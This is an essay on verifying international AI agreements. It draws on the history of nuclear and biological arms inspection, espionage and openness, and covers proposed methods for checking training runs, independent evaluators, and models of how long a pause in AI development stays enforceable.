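Inspections have to be thorough enough to make cheating a bad bet. But if they reveal too much, the rival will gain more by using what it has learned, in an attack or a better-aimed arms programme, than by keeping the agreement. An agreement that depends on inspection is therefore possible only if:

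minimum transparency needed ≤ maximum openness that is safe

The minimum chance of detection needed to deter cheating depends on how tempting it is to cheat. Suppose that, compared with a collapse of the agreement, keeping it is worth *V* to a state and secretly finishing a banned weapon is worth *G*. Trying costs *k* and has a chance *f* of succeeding in a given period. If the attempt fails, inspectors catch the state with probability *t*. In Coe and Vaynman's formula, simplified here by leaving out discounting, the state will comply if *t* is at least (*fG* − *k* − *fV*)/((1 − *f*)*V*).

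If *G* is 40, *V* is 10, *k* is 1 and *f* is 10%, inspectors need a 22% chance of catching a failed attempt. If the state can work faster, raising *f* to 20%, inspectors need a 62.5% chance. The numbers are invented, but they show why a weapon that a state can build quickly needs much closer monitoring.

The most inspection a state can safely allow depends on what else the inspectors would see. Coe and Vaynman compare two possible nuclear bans. A ban on producing uranium or plutonium for bombs would require visits to a few large plants that work slowly. A ban on turning the material into bombs would require more inspection, because the work is small, quick and easy to disguise as ordinary explosives testing. Inspectors would have to visit many military bases, which are more sensitive than the plants.

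In the model, a deal would always be possible if inspections revealed only cheating, even over a weapon that gave its owner a decisive advantage. Each side would see the other's violation as soon as it began and could respond as well as it could have without a deal. This is encouraging for AI, but it assumes that inspectors can recognise a violation.

### Saddam's palaces and Britain's bare cupboard

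After the 1991 Gulf War, United Nations inspectors went to Iraq to make sure it gave up its nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. Iraq had suspended its programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing the inspectors, mostly at Saddam Hussein's palaces and his Special Security Office. The inspectors had good reason to look there, because the palaces were big enough to hide weapons work and the security office was responsible for concealing it.

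Saddam had good reason to keep inspectors out of his palaces. He lived there, the same office protected his life, and the United States was trying to help Iraqis overthrow him. The CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to contact plotters. Recordings of Saddam's meetings show his officials discussing whether the inspectors' latest request would endanger the regime. American officials mostly took his refusals as proof that he had weapons to hide. Hendrycks and Khoja want governments to draw a similar conclusion about a rival that fortifies its data centres.

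Coe and Vaynman believe the 2003 war would not have happened without the trade-off. That is hard to know, since Saddam planned to restart his programmes once sanctions ended and some American officials wanted to remove him anyway. But the recordings are strong evidence that a government with no banned weapons can still have reason to fear inspectors.

Britain was reluctant to accept arms inspections between the world wars. The naval treaties of Washington and London limited large warships without inspectors, because a battleship took years to build and spies could see it in the dockyard. Limits on armies and air forces were harder to check, since a factory that made airliners could soon make bombers. Allied inspectors had monitored such limits in defeated Germany, and France wanted inspections in any wider agreement. The British Admiralty objected that inspections would reveal how far its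 stocks of war material had fallen. One minister worried that the "bareness of the cupboard" might convince France that Britain's promise to defend it was worthless.

Arms races in the settings that Coe and Vaynman studied account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over two centuries, though the trade-off between transparency and security may not have caused all of that spending. They chose a few well-documented negotiations from those periods, so their case that the trade-off can stop an agreement is much stronger than their case that it usually does.

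### Watching from above

A state can avoid the trade-off if it can check on its rival without the rival granting it access. In July 1955 President Eisenhower proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union exchange maps of their military bases and let each other photograph them from the air. Khrushchev rejected the proposal, known as "Open Skies", as a plan for spying. American U-2 planes photographed the Soviet Union anyway from 1956 until a Soviet missile shot one down in 1960, and satellites took over that summer.

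A proposal to freeze the number of long-range missiles failed in 1964, but a similar agreement, SALT I, succeeded in 1972. Coe and Vaynman attribute the difference to better satellites, which by then could count missile silos reliably. Both sides promised not to interfere with each other's satellites or deliberately hide missiles from them, and neither had to admit inspectors.

Satellites could not track the smaller missiles that the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty banned in 1987, because trucks could move them at night. The United States first proposed inspections anywhere, at any time, then realised it did not want Soviet inspectors in its most secret factories. The final treaty allowed continuous monitoring of only one missile factory on each side. At the Soviet factory, a sensor showed whether a missile leaving the plant was of the banned type without revealing the design of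 the permitted ones.

*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes another device from the same treaty, a neutron detector that could distinguish the banned SS-20 missile from the permitted SS-25. The two looked alike from outside but carried different warheads. Inspectors could tell which missile they were inspecting while learning little else. The Soviet leadership had also changed its mind about the danger of inspection, concluding that the generals who opposed it were mostly protecting themselves from embarrassment.

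President George H. W. Bush revived Open Skies in 1989. The first countries signed a treaty in 1992, 27 had signed within a few years of the Cold War's end, and the treaty took effect in 2002. Members flew more than 1,500 observation flights under rules that limited what anyone could learn. A country gave 72 hours' notice before arriving, carried officials from the host country on board, and used cameras just sharp enough to tell a tank from a truck. Every member could buy copies of the photographs, which helped countries without satellites.

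The United States left the Open Skies Treaty in November 2020, complaining that Russia restricted flights over Kaliningrad and near its border with Georgia. American officials also accused Russia of using its flights to choose targets in the United States and Europe. Russia left in December 2021. The flights had worked as designed for most of two decades, but the two largest members had satellites and could do without the flights. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear warheads, expired in February 2026.

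### A ban that nobody checked

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 banned the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons but provided no inspectors. A member that suspected cheating could complain to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto, an arrangement Baruch had warned against.

The Soviet Union helped draft the convention, then violated it on a huge scale. Within two years it had set up Biopreparat, a network of supposedly civilian laboratories and drug factories. The whole programme employed tens of thousands of people and worked on anthrax, plague and smallpox. In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. American intelligence suspected the real cause but could not prove it, and some prominent American scientists found the official story plausible.

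Western governments learned how large the Soviet biological weapons programme was only after Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of its institutes, defected to Britain in 1989. Ken Alibek, the deputy head of Biopreparat, later said he had assumed the Americans were cheating too. He stopped believing this in December 1991, when he toured former American weapons sites and found no such programme. If Soviet scientists had made such visits in the 1970s, they would have lost one excuse for their own work, although their government might still have continued it.

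Biological weapons programs are hard to inspect because a fermenter that grows bacteria for a vaccine can also grow them for a weapon, and a laboratory can destroy the evidence quickly. In 1992 Russia, Britain and the United States agreed to visit each other's sites, but the visits soon stopped. Russia would not open its military laboratories, and Western drug companies disliked having Russian inspectors in their plants. In 2001 the American government rejected a draft inspection system for all members of the Biological Weapons Convention, arguing that it would miss cheats while exposing military and commercial secrets. In Coe and Vaynman's terms, the government thought the minimum transparency needed to detect cheating was higher than the maximum that was safe.

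### What inspectors could check in AI

The same data centre can serve office workers or train a dangerous model, much as a biology lab can be used for peaceful or harmful work. But for now, data centres for advanced AI are very large and, like battleships, hard to hide. A cluster of 100,000 advanced chips uses well over 100 megawatts of electricity, nearly all of which leaves the building as heat. Satellites can photograph the building and its power lines, and infrared sensors can detect the heat.

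| What to check | Methods that exist | Methods that are proposed or unproven |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Sales and customs records; inspectors who count them | Tamper-proof chips that report where they are and what they run |
| Buildings and power | Satellite pictures; electricity records | Sensors that tell training apart from ordinary use |
| Large training runs | Developers' own records and reports | Monitors on the cables between chips; repeating samples of the training |
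| Finished models | Tests by outside evaluators | Proof that the tested model is the one in use; tests that reliably reveal hidden goals |

Existing methods are good at finding large data centres but poor at showing what they do. In a 2025 RAND study, Mauricio Baker and his colleagues described six largely independent layers of monitoring that states could use to verify AI agreements. One relies on security features inside the chips, two on devices attached to the chips, and three on people, for example by protecting whistleblowers. The researchers concluded that states could eventually verify rules for large-scale AI, but that much of the technology still had to be built or tested against determined attempts to cheat.

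How much inspectors would need to see depends on where the AI is developed. A government project in its own guarded data centre would stand out from civilian AI, as *The Manhattan Trap* predicts. But most advanced AI today comes from companies, and Vaynman and Volpe's worry about telling military from civilian uses applies when a company trains its most dangerous model in the same building that serves its customers.

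Fujimoto and Benz point out that nuclear inspectors make physical measurements that any trained expert can check, while AI researchers have no accepted way to detect a harmful tendency in a model before it causes harm. Methods for studying a model's inner workings are not yet reliable enough to settle disagreements between friendly experts, let alone hostile governments. An agreement that limits the size of training runs would therefore be much easier to verify than one that requires models to be safe.

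### Proving compliance without showing the model

Several proposed methods try to do for AI what the factory sensor did for missiles. The best developed starts with a mathematical fingerprint, a short string of characters that a computer calculates from a file. Anyone who changes the file changes the fingerprint, but nobody can work out the file from the fingerprint alone. A check on a training run might go like this:

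1. While it trains a model, the developer regularly saves a copy of the weights and gives the inspectors the fingerprint of each copy.
2. The inspectors pick a few stretches of the training at random.
3. A sealed computer that both sides trust repeats those stretches, using the developer's data and the saved weights.
4. The computer reports only whether the results match the fingerprints and whether the training broke the rules.

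The inspectors never see the weights or the training methods, and they don't need to repeat much of the work. If a developer has falsified a fraction *f* of the record and the inspectors check *n* random stretches, they will find at least one false stretch with probability 1 − (1 − *f*)^*n*. If 5% of the record is false, 60 checks will find a false stretch about 95% of the time.

Some of the necessary technology exists. Recent Nvidia chips can keep data encrypted while they process it and issue a signed statement of which software they are running. Cryptographers can also prove that a computer followed a given procedure without revealing the data it used, but these "zero-knowledge" proofs are still far too slow for the largest training runs. Even repeating a stretch of training exactly is difficult, because tiny differences in how chips round numbers can change the result.

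Finding a computer that both sides trust is a harder problem. Chinese officials would hesitate to rely on a security feature designed in California. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain whether its H20 chip contained a back door, and Nvidia denied that it did. Devices attached to the outside of a data centre may be easier to agree on, since engineers from both countries could build them together and take them apart afterwards.

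None of this helps with a data centre that inspectors don't know about. Allison and Herzog (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, note that before 1991 international nuclear inspectors monitored the sites Iraq declared with cameras, seals and regular visits, but largely missed the bomb programme it ran elsewhere. Critics of MAIM who doubt that spies can track a rival's AI would have the same doubts about finding hidden data centres. Under a treaty, inspectors would probably have to track chips from the few factories that can make them. This would be harder for chips made in China than for those made in Taiwan, because inspectors would have to enter Chinese factories that American export controls have tried to cripple.

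### Evaluators inside the companies

AI companies have begun to accept more intrusive inspection by people who work for neither rival government. In June 2026, Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposed a law requiring every leading developer to engage at least one qualified independent evaluator. In September, Amodei's essay "We Must Pace the Frontier" went further, calling for evaluators to have permanent access to each company, much like an employee's.

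According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, these evaluators would check that a company follows its own safety rules, report incidents, and help assess whether its models have acquired the wrong goals. They would examine how a company trains its models as well as the finished product, "at the level of nuts and bolts". They would also have far more time than the outside testers Brundage described in 2025.

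Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*, reported that Anthropic would give evaluators this access without waiting for others. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. In November, Amodei (2026) followed up with principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. A voluntary pledge is useful while companies want to keep it, but a company that fell behind could withdraw its evaluators' access.

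Amodei's second step is for companies in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of development. Evaluators could help by giving each company some assurance that its competitors were keeping to the limits. His third step is to seek an agreement with authoritarian governments, which he expects to be much harder. He also wants to keep restricting China's access to chips.

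Evaluators who satisfy an American company's competitors would not necessarily satisfy China. Coe and Vaynman note that a third party can in principle remove the trade-off by seeing everything and reporting only whether a state has complied. But both governments would have to believe that the third party was impartial and that spies could not infiltrate it, and the CIA's use of the Iraq inspections is a bad precedent. An evaluator with an employee's access to Anthropic would be a valuable target for Chinese intelligence, and Chinese officials might not trust an evaluator that an American company had chosen. The pledges are still useful practice, since nobody yet knows what a permanent inspector in an AI company should look at or how to stop one from leaking.

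### The shrinking time to respond

Finding a violation helps only if there is still time to respond. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause between two countries and finds that the time to respond gets shorter even if both keep their promises.

In the model, one country is six months ahead, and its rival makes about 81% of its progress by picking up the leader's ideas. When the leader pauses, the supply of new ideas runs out, so a rival that cheats needs 12 months to catch up instead of six. But both countries keep installing chips during the pause, and their computing power doubles every six months. A rival that waits two years before cheating has 16 times as much computing power and can catch up in 5.7 months.

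Gan adds a game in which each country gets a payoff of 2.5 if both keep the agreement and 1.0 if both race. A country that cheats gets 3.2 if it succeeds, but only 1.0 if its rival finds out in time and restarts its own programme. Cheating is therefore worth, on average, 1.0 plus 2.2 times the chance of success. Keeping the agreement is better if that chance is below 68%, so inspectors need only about a 32% chance of discovering a violation in time to deter cheating.

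With less time, inspectors have to work harder to keep the same chance of catching a country that cheats. The table gives the required effort as the average number of discoveries they would make per month if a country were cheating. Each country gains 1.5 from the agreement and won't spend more than that on monitoring, which in the example limits the effort to 0.056 discoveries per month.

| Months since the pause began | Months a cheating rival needs to catch up | Monitoring needed to deter it | Will both countries pay for it? |
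|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.032 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.6 | 0.045 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.1 | 0.054 | Yes |
| 24 | 5.7 | 0.067 | No |

The agreement stops being worthwhile after 18.9 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends this limit to 31.8 months, while doubling the cost prevents the agreement from starting at all. The limit falls to 10.9 months if each country needs two months to restart its programme after a discovery. It rises to 25.5 months if the agreement also commits the rival to match the leader's safety research, because both countries then have more to lose from a breakdown.

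Restraint is harder to enforce in this case when the two states are closely matched, because there is less time before the one behind catches up. A rival six months behind but with as much computing power as the leader could catch up 4.4 months after the start, and deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring. At the baseline cost, no agreement would be possible. This weakens the hope that evenly matched states will find it easier to agree.

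Gan chose the payoffs and costs as illustrations, so month 18.9 isn't a reliable date to plan a treaty around. The result also depends on what counts as a successful violation. In the model, a cheating rival can overtake a paused leader and still finish second after the leader restarts, so that date matters only if a temporary lead is useful in itself. The more general finding, that a pause in AI research becomes easier to break as computing power grows, doesn't depend on the exact numbers.

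Two features of the model make agreement look easier than it would be. First, the 32% chance of discovery is enough to deter a government that calculates as the model assumes, but a government that cheated anyway would succeed about two times in three. Cutting its chance of success to 10% at the start of the pause would take about six times as much monitoring, far more than either country would pay for in the example. Second, Gan counts only the money and effort that monitoring takes. If closer monitoring also gives away secrets, as Coe and Vaynman expect, the model understates its drawbacks and the agreement would end sooner.

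The threat to restart must also be believable. Fear of catastrophe gives governments a reason to sign an agreement, but it can weaken this threat. If racing is extremely dangerous, a leader that discovers a violation may prefer to stay paused and accept second place. Gan based his model on a scenario in which a race carries an 80% chance of catastrophe. With that scenario's risks, the threat becomes credible only after six months of safety research, and the agreement works only from about month 6 to month 10.

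### Plan A and the shrinking project

The most detailed design for such an agreement is "AI 2040: Plan A", a scenario the AI Futures Project published in 2026. As Gan summarises it, the United States and China agree in 2029 not to race to superintelligence. They pause in 2035, when AI is about as capable as the best human experts, and resume in 2040. Each country declares its computing power, and inspectors count chips and audit data centres. Large training runs take place only in audited clusters, and researchers work in the open.

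The pause in Gan's example begins at an earlier stage of AI development, so its catch-up times don't apply directly to Plan A. But computing power can grow a lot in five years. The simplest remedy would be to limit the number of new chips as well as what people do with them. Catch-up times would then fall much more slowly, but both countries would have to give up some ordinary AI services, which would make the agreement less attractive.

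Limits on chips would not stop algorithms from improving. In 2024, researchers at Epoch AI estimated that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance in language models had halved about every eight months. If that rate continued, a training run that needs 100,000 chips at the start of a five-year pause would need about 550 at the end. Inspectors would be very unlikely to miss 100,000 chips, but they could miss 550, which would fit in an ordinary office building.

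Defenders of verification can reply that the estimate comes from a period when thousands of researchers were free to look for better methods and had more chips every year to test them on. Under a pause, most of those researchers would be doing other work, and inspectors could see large experiments in declared data centres. A secret group with a few thousand chips would make slower progress and would have to keep all its staff quiet. As methods improve, an agreement can also lower the size at which a training run counts as a violation. Gan suggests a standard of detection that becomes stricter over time, or an earlier restart date.

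This is a good reply for the first years of a pause. Later, a stricter standard would send inspectors to many more buildings, most of them used for harmless work and full of other people's secrets. Inspecting AI would then be less like inspecting a battleship and more like inspecting a Soviet drug factory. Allison and Herzog describe a similar problem with nuclear weapons. Commercial technology that can help a state hide a bomb programme improves steadily, while detection improves in bursts, usually after a scandal such as the discovery of Iraq's programme. Under an AI agreement, detection would have to improve before such a scandal.

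Plan A's open research would help inspectors estimate how small a secret project could be, because they would know how good the published methods were. But states would be disclosing their methods as well as admitting inspectors, and anyone planning a secret project could read the same papers.

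## Do secrets hold, and does sharing spread the danger?

Published research would help a secret AI project less if its staff would soon have learned the same methods anyway. People who favor guarding a lead believe secrecy can delay a rival long enough to matter, while people who favor openness often believe sharing does little harm. The history of nuclear technology offers evidence on both beliefs. The United States hid its methods from the Soviet Union during the Second World War, published an outline of them in August 1945, and from 1953 offered other countries help with civilian nuclear technology.

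### What the spies gave Stalin

The bomb the Soviet Union tested in August 1949 was a copy of the American plutonium bomb. According to *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance*, Soviet agents had sent home about 10,000 pages of technical material from the Manhattan Project, although fewer than one in a thousand of the project's employees were spies. Two of the spies separately supplied the bomb's design, which reassured Soviet leaders that the design would work and was not an American trick.

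Historians disagree about how much time spying saved the Soviet Union. David Holloway, who wrote *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994), thinks it could have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without any spying, which implies a saving of two to three years. A Carnegie Corporation profile of his work (1995) puts the saving at "months or even years", and the Federation of American Scientists mentions estimates of about two years. The historian Michael Gordin points out that Soviet scientists checked and rechecked everything the spies sent. He considers it an open question whether the spying saved any time at all, though he accepts that it "surely saved much uncertainty". *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* is closer to Holloway's view, reasonably arguing that checking a design is usually easier than inventing one.

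Stolen papers helped only people who could understand them and were willing to believe them. *David Holloway's Interview* (National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, 2018) describes how a British report explaining that a bomb was feasible reached Moscow in October 1941. Nobody acted on it, partly because the German army was approaching the city and partly because Lavrentiy Beria, the head of the secret police, suspected a trap. Soviet physicists were also good enough to make a lot of progress without stolen papers. In 1941 two of them calculated that a bomb might need only about 10 kilograms of uranium. They started from a paper that Rudolf Peierls, a refugee physicist in Britain, had published after wondering whether he should. Peierls and a colleague used the same work to persuade the British government that a bomb was possible.

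The Soviet project's worst shortage was of uranium rather than knowledge. In August 1945 its leaders did not know where they would get enough uranium. Soviet investigators had found 100 tons of uranium oxide hidden in a German town, and Igor Kurchatov, the project's scientific head, thought this saved a year on the first experimental reactor. That find may therefore have saved a third to a half as much time as all the spying.

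Spying did, however, help the Soviet Union get around its shortage of good uranium ore, after the United States and Britain had tried to buy up the world's best supplies. Poor ore was good enough for making plutonium, but separating enough bomb-grade uranium from it would have been slower and more expensive. The stolen plutonium bomb design therefore made Western control of good ore much less useful. AI is similarly controlled through both secrecy and chip export restrictions. If a rival learns how to train a model with fewer chips, the export restrictions become less effective too.

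American security was strict but ineffective. Wellerstein (2015) notes in *Why spy?* that General Leslie Groves's officers read mail and listened to phone calls at Los Alamos but caught no spies there. Groves worried at least as much about Congress as about spies, because Congress might have cut off funding if it had learned of the project. An AI project that put most of its effort into keeping journalists and politicians away could also fail to catch spies.

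If spying saved two years, a project without leaks would have kept the American monopoly for about six years instead of four. The extra time would have mattered, but secrecy could not have made the monopoly permanent. Secrecy also left American officials guessing about Soviet progress. Asterisk's *How Long Until Armageddon?* reports that American forecasts of the first Soviet bomb ranged from two years to never, and that the test shocked nearly everyone.

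Two years could still matter a lot. In 1950 Stalin agreed to support North Korea's invasion of the South, partly because he thought his new bomb would deter the Americans from intervening. Discovering spies also did damage. The exposure in 1946 of Alan Nunn May, a British physicist who had passed secrets to Moscow, may have made it harder for American politicians to support international control of atomic energy just as talks on it were beginning.

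### What the Americans published

Within days of the bombing of Nagasaki, the American government released the *Smyth Report*, an official account of how it had made the bomb. The report, by the Princeton physicist Henry DeWolf Smyth (1945), described the scale of the project and the main routes to a weapon but left out many technical details. The government thought that voters in a democracy should know about the bomb and that the Soviet Union would soon learn most of what the report contained anyway. General Leslie Groves, who directed the project, also wanted an official account to show the thousands of people who had worked on it, and the journalists already asking questions, the limits of what could be made public.

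Groves thought the important secrets were the advanced technical ones. His critics replied that an outline of the whole project would save a rival a lot of time by showing which methods had worked. Gordin thinks the critics were "more right than wrong". Soviet managers used the report as a checklist of problems and as a textbook for the thousands of engineers who joined the project. The translators compared different American editions to see what the censors had changed.

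No historian has separately estimated how much time the Smyth report saved the Soviets, whose spies filled many of the gaps Smyth had left. Stalin had chosen to follow the American path because he thought it the fastest and most reliable, and the report and the stolen documents together described that path well. Because the Soviets had both, it is hard to know what would have happened if the Americans had published the report and kept everything else secret.

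The *Smyth Report* is a warning to companies that announce results while hiding their methods, because announcing that a particular approach works shows competitors where to look. In September 2024, for example, OpenAI showed that a model could solve much harder problems if it reasoned for longer before answering. The company hid most of the model's reasoning and published few details of the training. Four months later DeepSeek released R1, which worked in a similar way.

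### How far behind the followers are

The lead in AI is much shorter than four years. Researchers usually measure it by finding when the leader released a model as good as the follower's latest one. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, published two such estimates using an index that combines many tests. Britain's AI Security Institute made another in July 2026, which *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) compares with the institute's earlier results. An older Epoch estimate comes from Özcan and colleagues.

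| Estimate | What it compares | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, 2024 | Open-weight models with the best closed ones, on various tasks | 5 to 22 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | Open-weight models with the best models overall | About 3 months on average |
| Epoch AI, January 2026 | Chinese models with the best American ones, since 2023 | 7 months on average, ranging from 4 to 14 |
| AI Security Institute, 2025 | Open-weight models with closed ones, on cyber tasks only | 6 to 10 months |
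| AI Security Institute, July 2026 | Open-weight models with closed ones, on cyber tasks only | 4 to 7 months |

These estimates measure different things, so they do not form a single trend. Some open-weight models are American, and some Chinese models are closed. The two cyber estimates are the easiest to compare, and they suggest the gap in that field has narrowed. But Commey points out that the institute has not published a model-by-model breakdown of the 2025 figure, and its evidence from long simulated attacks covers only a handful of cases.

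All the figures compare released models, but the contest between states may depend on unreleased ones. A developer that keeps its best system private for six months could be much further ahead than these figures show. The lag also doesn't measure cost or convenience. Commey cites the institute's estimate that one long simulated attack would cost about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, but $1.19 with DeepSeek's V4-Pro at advertised prices. An attacker might prefer a slightly weaker model that is 70 times cheaper to run.

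The average lag of Chinese models suggests that American companies have for years kept a lead of several months. That lead is shorter than Anthropic and Leopold Aschenbrenner want, and it exists partly because American companies have more chips. Better secrecy could lengthen it only by slowing the spread of knowledge.

### Theft, copying and independent discovery

Most public evidence of theft from American AI companies concerns documents. In January 2026 a jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and of stealing trade secrets about the company's AI computing systems. In 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messages, which included discussions of its technology. Model weights have leaked too. Copies of Meta's first LLaMA model were circulating freely online about a week after the company gave approved researchers access to it in February 2023. The leak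 showed how quickly weights can spread, but the model was well behind the best systems of the time, so it didn't show that a rival could steal the most valuable weights.

Companies have offered more detailed evidence of distillation, or training on a rival model's answers. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Anthropic sells the product it says they copied and supports tighter controls on China, and outsiders cannot easily check its figures. Even if the figures are accurate, they do not show how much the exchanges improved the Chinese models. Distillation alone is more useful for catching up with the copied model than for overtaking it.

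How much theft matters depends on what separates the leader from its rivals. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* argues that spies can most easily pass on simple, abstract ideas, such as the principle of a bomb design. If AI improves mainly because developers use more computing power, there may be few such ideas to steal. A good researcher's sense of which experiments are worth trying is harder to write down, so a rival may have to hire the researcher. A rival that steals a model's weights can use the model without the ideas or the researcher, but the theft does not give it the ability to design the next model.

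Commey gives a simple way to estimate how long a rival would take to get an equally good model through independent work, theft or distillation. If each route's chance of success stays constant from month to month, and the average waits for the separate routes are *a*, *b* and *c*, the average wait for the first success is 1/(1/*a* + 1/*b* + 1/*c*).

In an invented example, a rival would need 12 months on average to succeed through independent work, and 24 each through theft and distillation. If the rival pursues all three, the average wait for the first success is only 6 months. Perfect protection against theft raises that to 8 months, and stopping distillation as well raises it to 12. Strong security for model weights might therefore bring a disappointing gain if the other routes remain open, and independent discovery limits how long secrecy can delay a rival.

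### Could AI uncover secrets?

AI may speed up independent discovery. *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), which OpenAI published in February, examines whether AI will shorten how long states can keep secrets. The paper distinguishes two kinds of secret. "Social secrets" are facts about people, such as what ministers said about a war plan. "Technological secrets" are facts about the physical world or mathematics, which anyone clever enough could in principle discover.

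A model might infer a social secret from purchases, travel, past decisions and other unprotected information, but its answer might be wrong, and the government using it might have no way to check. A technological secret is more exposed because a rival can test the answer. Pruet and colleagues give the example of public-key cryptography, which lets strangers exchange encrypted messages without first agreeing on a secret key. British intelligence developed it in the early 1970s and kept it secret, but American researchers published their own version in 1976. If human researchers could rediscover the idea in a few years, an AI system that worked much faster might do so in months.

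The United States keeps some information secret for 50 or 75 years and some weapon designs indefinitely. Keeping secrets that long would make little sense if AI could soon work them out. A state could also copy encrypted messages now and wait for better mathematics or computers to break them. Pruet and colleagues therefore want AI companies to forecast these abilities, because measuring them only after a model exists would leave governments little time to change how they protect information.

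The paper presents the loss of secrecy as uncertain and cites no case in which AI reconstructed an important state secret. It also describes how research that once needed thousands of people and large test sites might happen inside a small data centre, where an outsider could see almost nothing. AI could therefore make old secrets easier to uncover and new projects harder to notice. This would be bad for anyone relying on secrecy to protect a lead, but it would not produce the openness Bohr wanted, because each government would learn things its rival had not chosen to reveal and still be unsure what the rival was building.

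### Atoms for Peace

In December 1953 President Eisenhower proposed that countries with nuclear technology share its peaceful uses with the rest of the world. Under his Atoms for Peace programme, the United States supplied research reactors, trained foreign scientists and declassified much information. Recipients generally promised not to use the help for weapons, and many accepted inspections.

India showed how the programme could go wrong. Canada supplied it with a research reactor, and the United States supplied heavy water for it, in return for promises of peaceful use. India used plutonium made in the reactor for a nuclear explosion in 1974, which it described as peaceful.

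The political scientist Matthew Fuhrmann tested whether India was unusual. In "Spreading Temptation", published in *International Security* in 2009, he collected more than 2,000 civilian nuclear cooperation agreements that pairs of countries signed between 1950 and 2000. He then examined, year by year, how the agreements a country had already signed related to its chances of starting a weapons programme or acquiring a bomb, accounting for other influences such as industrial capacity and military disputes.

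Fuhrmann found that countries that received more civilian nuclear help were more likely to start weapons programmes and to succeed, especially if they faced a military threat. About four in five of the countries that started such programmes had received civilian help first. The exceptions were the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain and France, which started before such help was widely available. Even apparently harmless assistance, such as training scientists or supplying a research reactor, raised the risk. Fuhrmann argued that civilian help makes a bomb cheaper and more likely to work, so leaders who later feel threatened are more tempted to build one.

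Most countries that received help never tried to build a bomb, and in replies that the journal published in 2010, Christoph Bluth, Matthew Kroenig and others disputed that the help explained the few that did. A government that already wants a bomb has an obvious reason to ask for a civilian reactor, so the ambition may have come before the help. Fuhrmann had tried to correct for this statistically, but such corrections rely on assumptions. The number of agreements is also a rough measure of help, since some led to large transfers of equipment and others to almost none.

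Kroenig's own research, also from 2009, pointed to a narrower danger. He found that countries were much more likely to acquire nuclear weapons if they had received especially sensitive help, such as bomb designs or uranium enrichment plants. In 2017 Nicholas Miller went further in *International Security*, arguing that nuclear energy programmes seldom lead to weapons. They improve a country's technical ability, but they also attract foreign intelligence services and make the country depend on suppliers who can punish it.

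Both sides agree that civilian nuclear help can make a country more able to build a bomb, but they disagree about how often it changes what the country does. The evidence for caution is strongest for the most sensitive technology and weaker for ordinary reactors or training. This distinction is harder to apply to AI, because the same model weights may help with both medical research and cyberattacks.

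Miller's argument also offers little reassurance about open weights. A country with a foreign reactor may need fuel, spare parts and continued goodwill from its supplier, but someone who has downloaded a model needs nothing more from its developer. Özcan and colleagues cite the allegation that Chinese researchers used Meta's models for military purposes even though the licence prohibited it. Meta could object but could not take the models back. Selling access to a model that stays on the developer's computers is closer to Atoms for Peace, because the developer can watch for misuse and cut the customer off.

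### Bostrom on openness and the lead

In "Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development" (2017), the philosopher Nick Bostrom considers several kinds of openness separately. He expects the short-run effects of greater openness to be mostly good. Once someone has written a program or made a discovery, others can use it at very little extra cost, so sharing spreads the benefits.

Bostrom is more worried about the long run. If developers share their source code and scientific methods, they may be nearly level when very advanced AI arrives, and none of them could then delay long for safety without falling behind. Openness about capability might have the same effect. But he thinks openness about safety methods and about a developer's goals is probably good in both the short and the long run.

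Bostrom's argument depends on how far the leader is ahead when a system nears superintelligence. Followers can copy a published method immediately, but a narrow gap in 2017 was not dangerous in itself, because no system was close to that point. A developer could therefore publish freely for years and become secretive later, as the leading American companies have roughly done. Google researchers published the Transformer, the design behind most current language models, in 2017, and the companies now withhold most of their advances. Chinese developers still benefit from the early openness, because they build on the same design and have trained many researchers who know how to improve it.

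Openness does less to make a race close if the gap between the competitors comes from chips. Two states that know the same methods may still be far apart if one has ten times as much computing power. Openness about methods would then reduce the American lead without removing it. But a more efficient method would help the state with fewer chips do things it would otherwise lack the computing power to do.

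A close race may also be less dangerous than Bostrom fears. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* cites a model by Eoghan Stafford, Robert Trager and Allan Dafoe in which a state far behind may take extreme risks because it has no other way to win, and catching up can make it more careful. The essay still concludes that spying is likely to increase the danger, because it also makes rivals more hostile. Voluntary publication would narrow the gap without that hostility, which is one reason to treat it differently from spying. Sharing a method might even reassure a frightened rival, though it would help an ambitious one just as much.

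Bostrom also recognises a danger in keeping everything secret, which is that a developer who succeeds alone may control the results alone. Someone who fears that outcome more than an accident has a reason to prefer several developers at a similar level, even though those developers would have less time for safety.

### Withholding a model that others can match

Bostrom writes mainly about research that leads to future systems. Daniel Commey's paper is about a developer that already has a dangerous model and must decide whether to publish it. He compares four policies: keeping the model on the developer's own computers, giving it to selected defenders before publishing it, publishing the weights with safeguards, and publishing them with very few.

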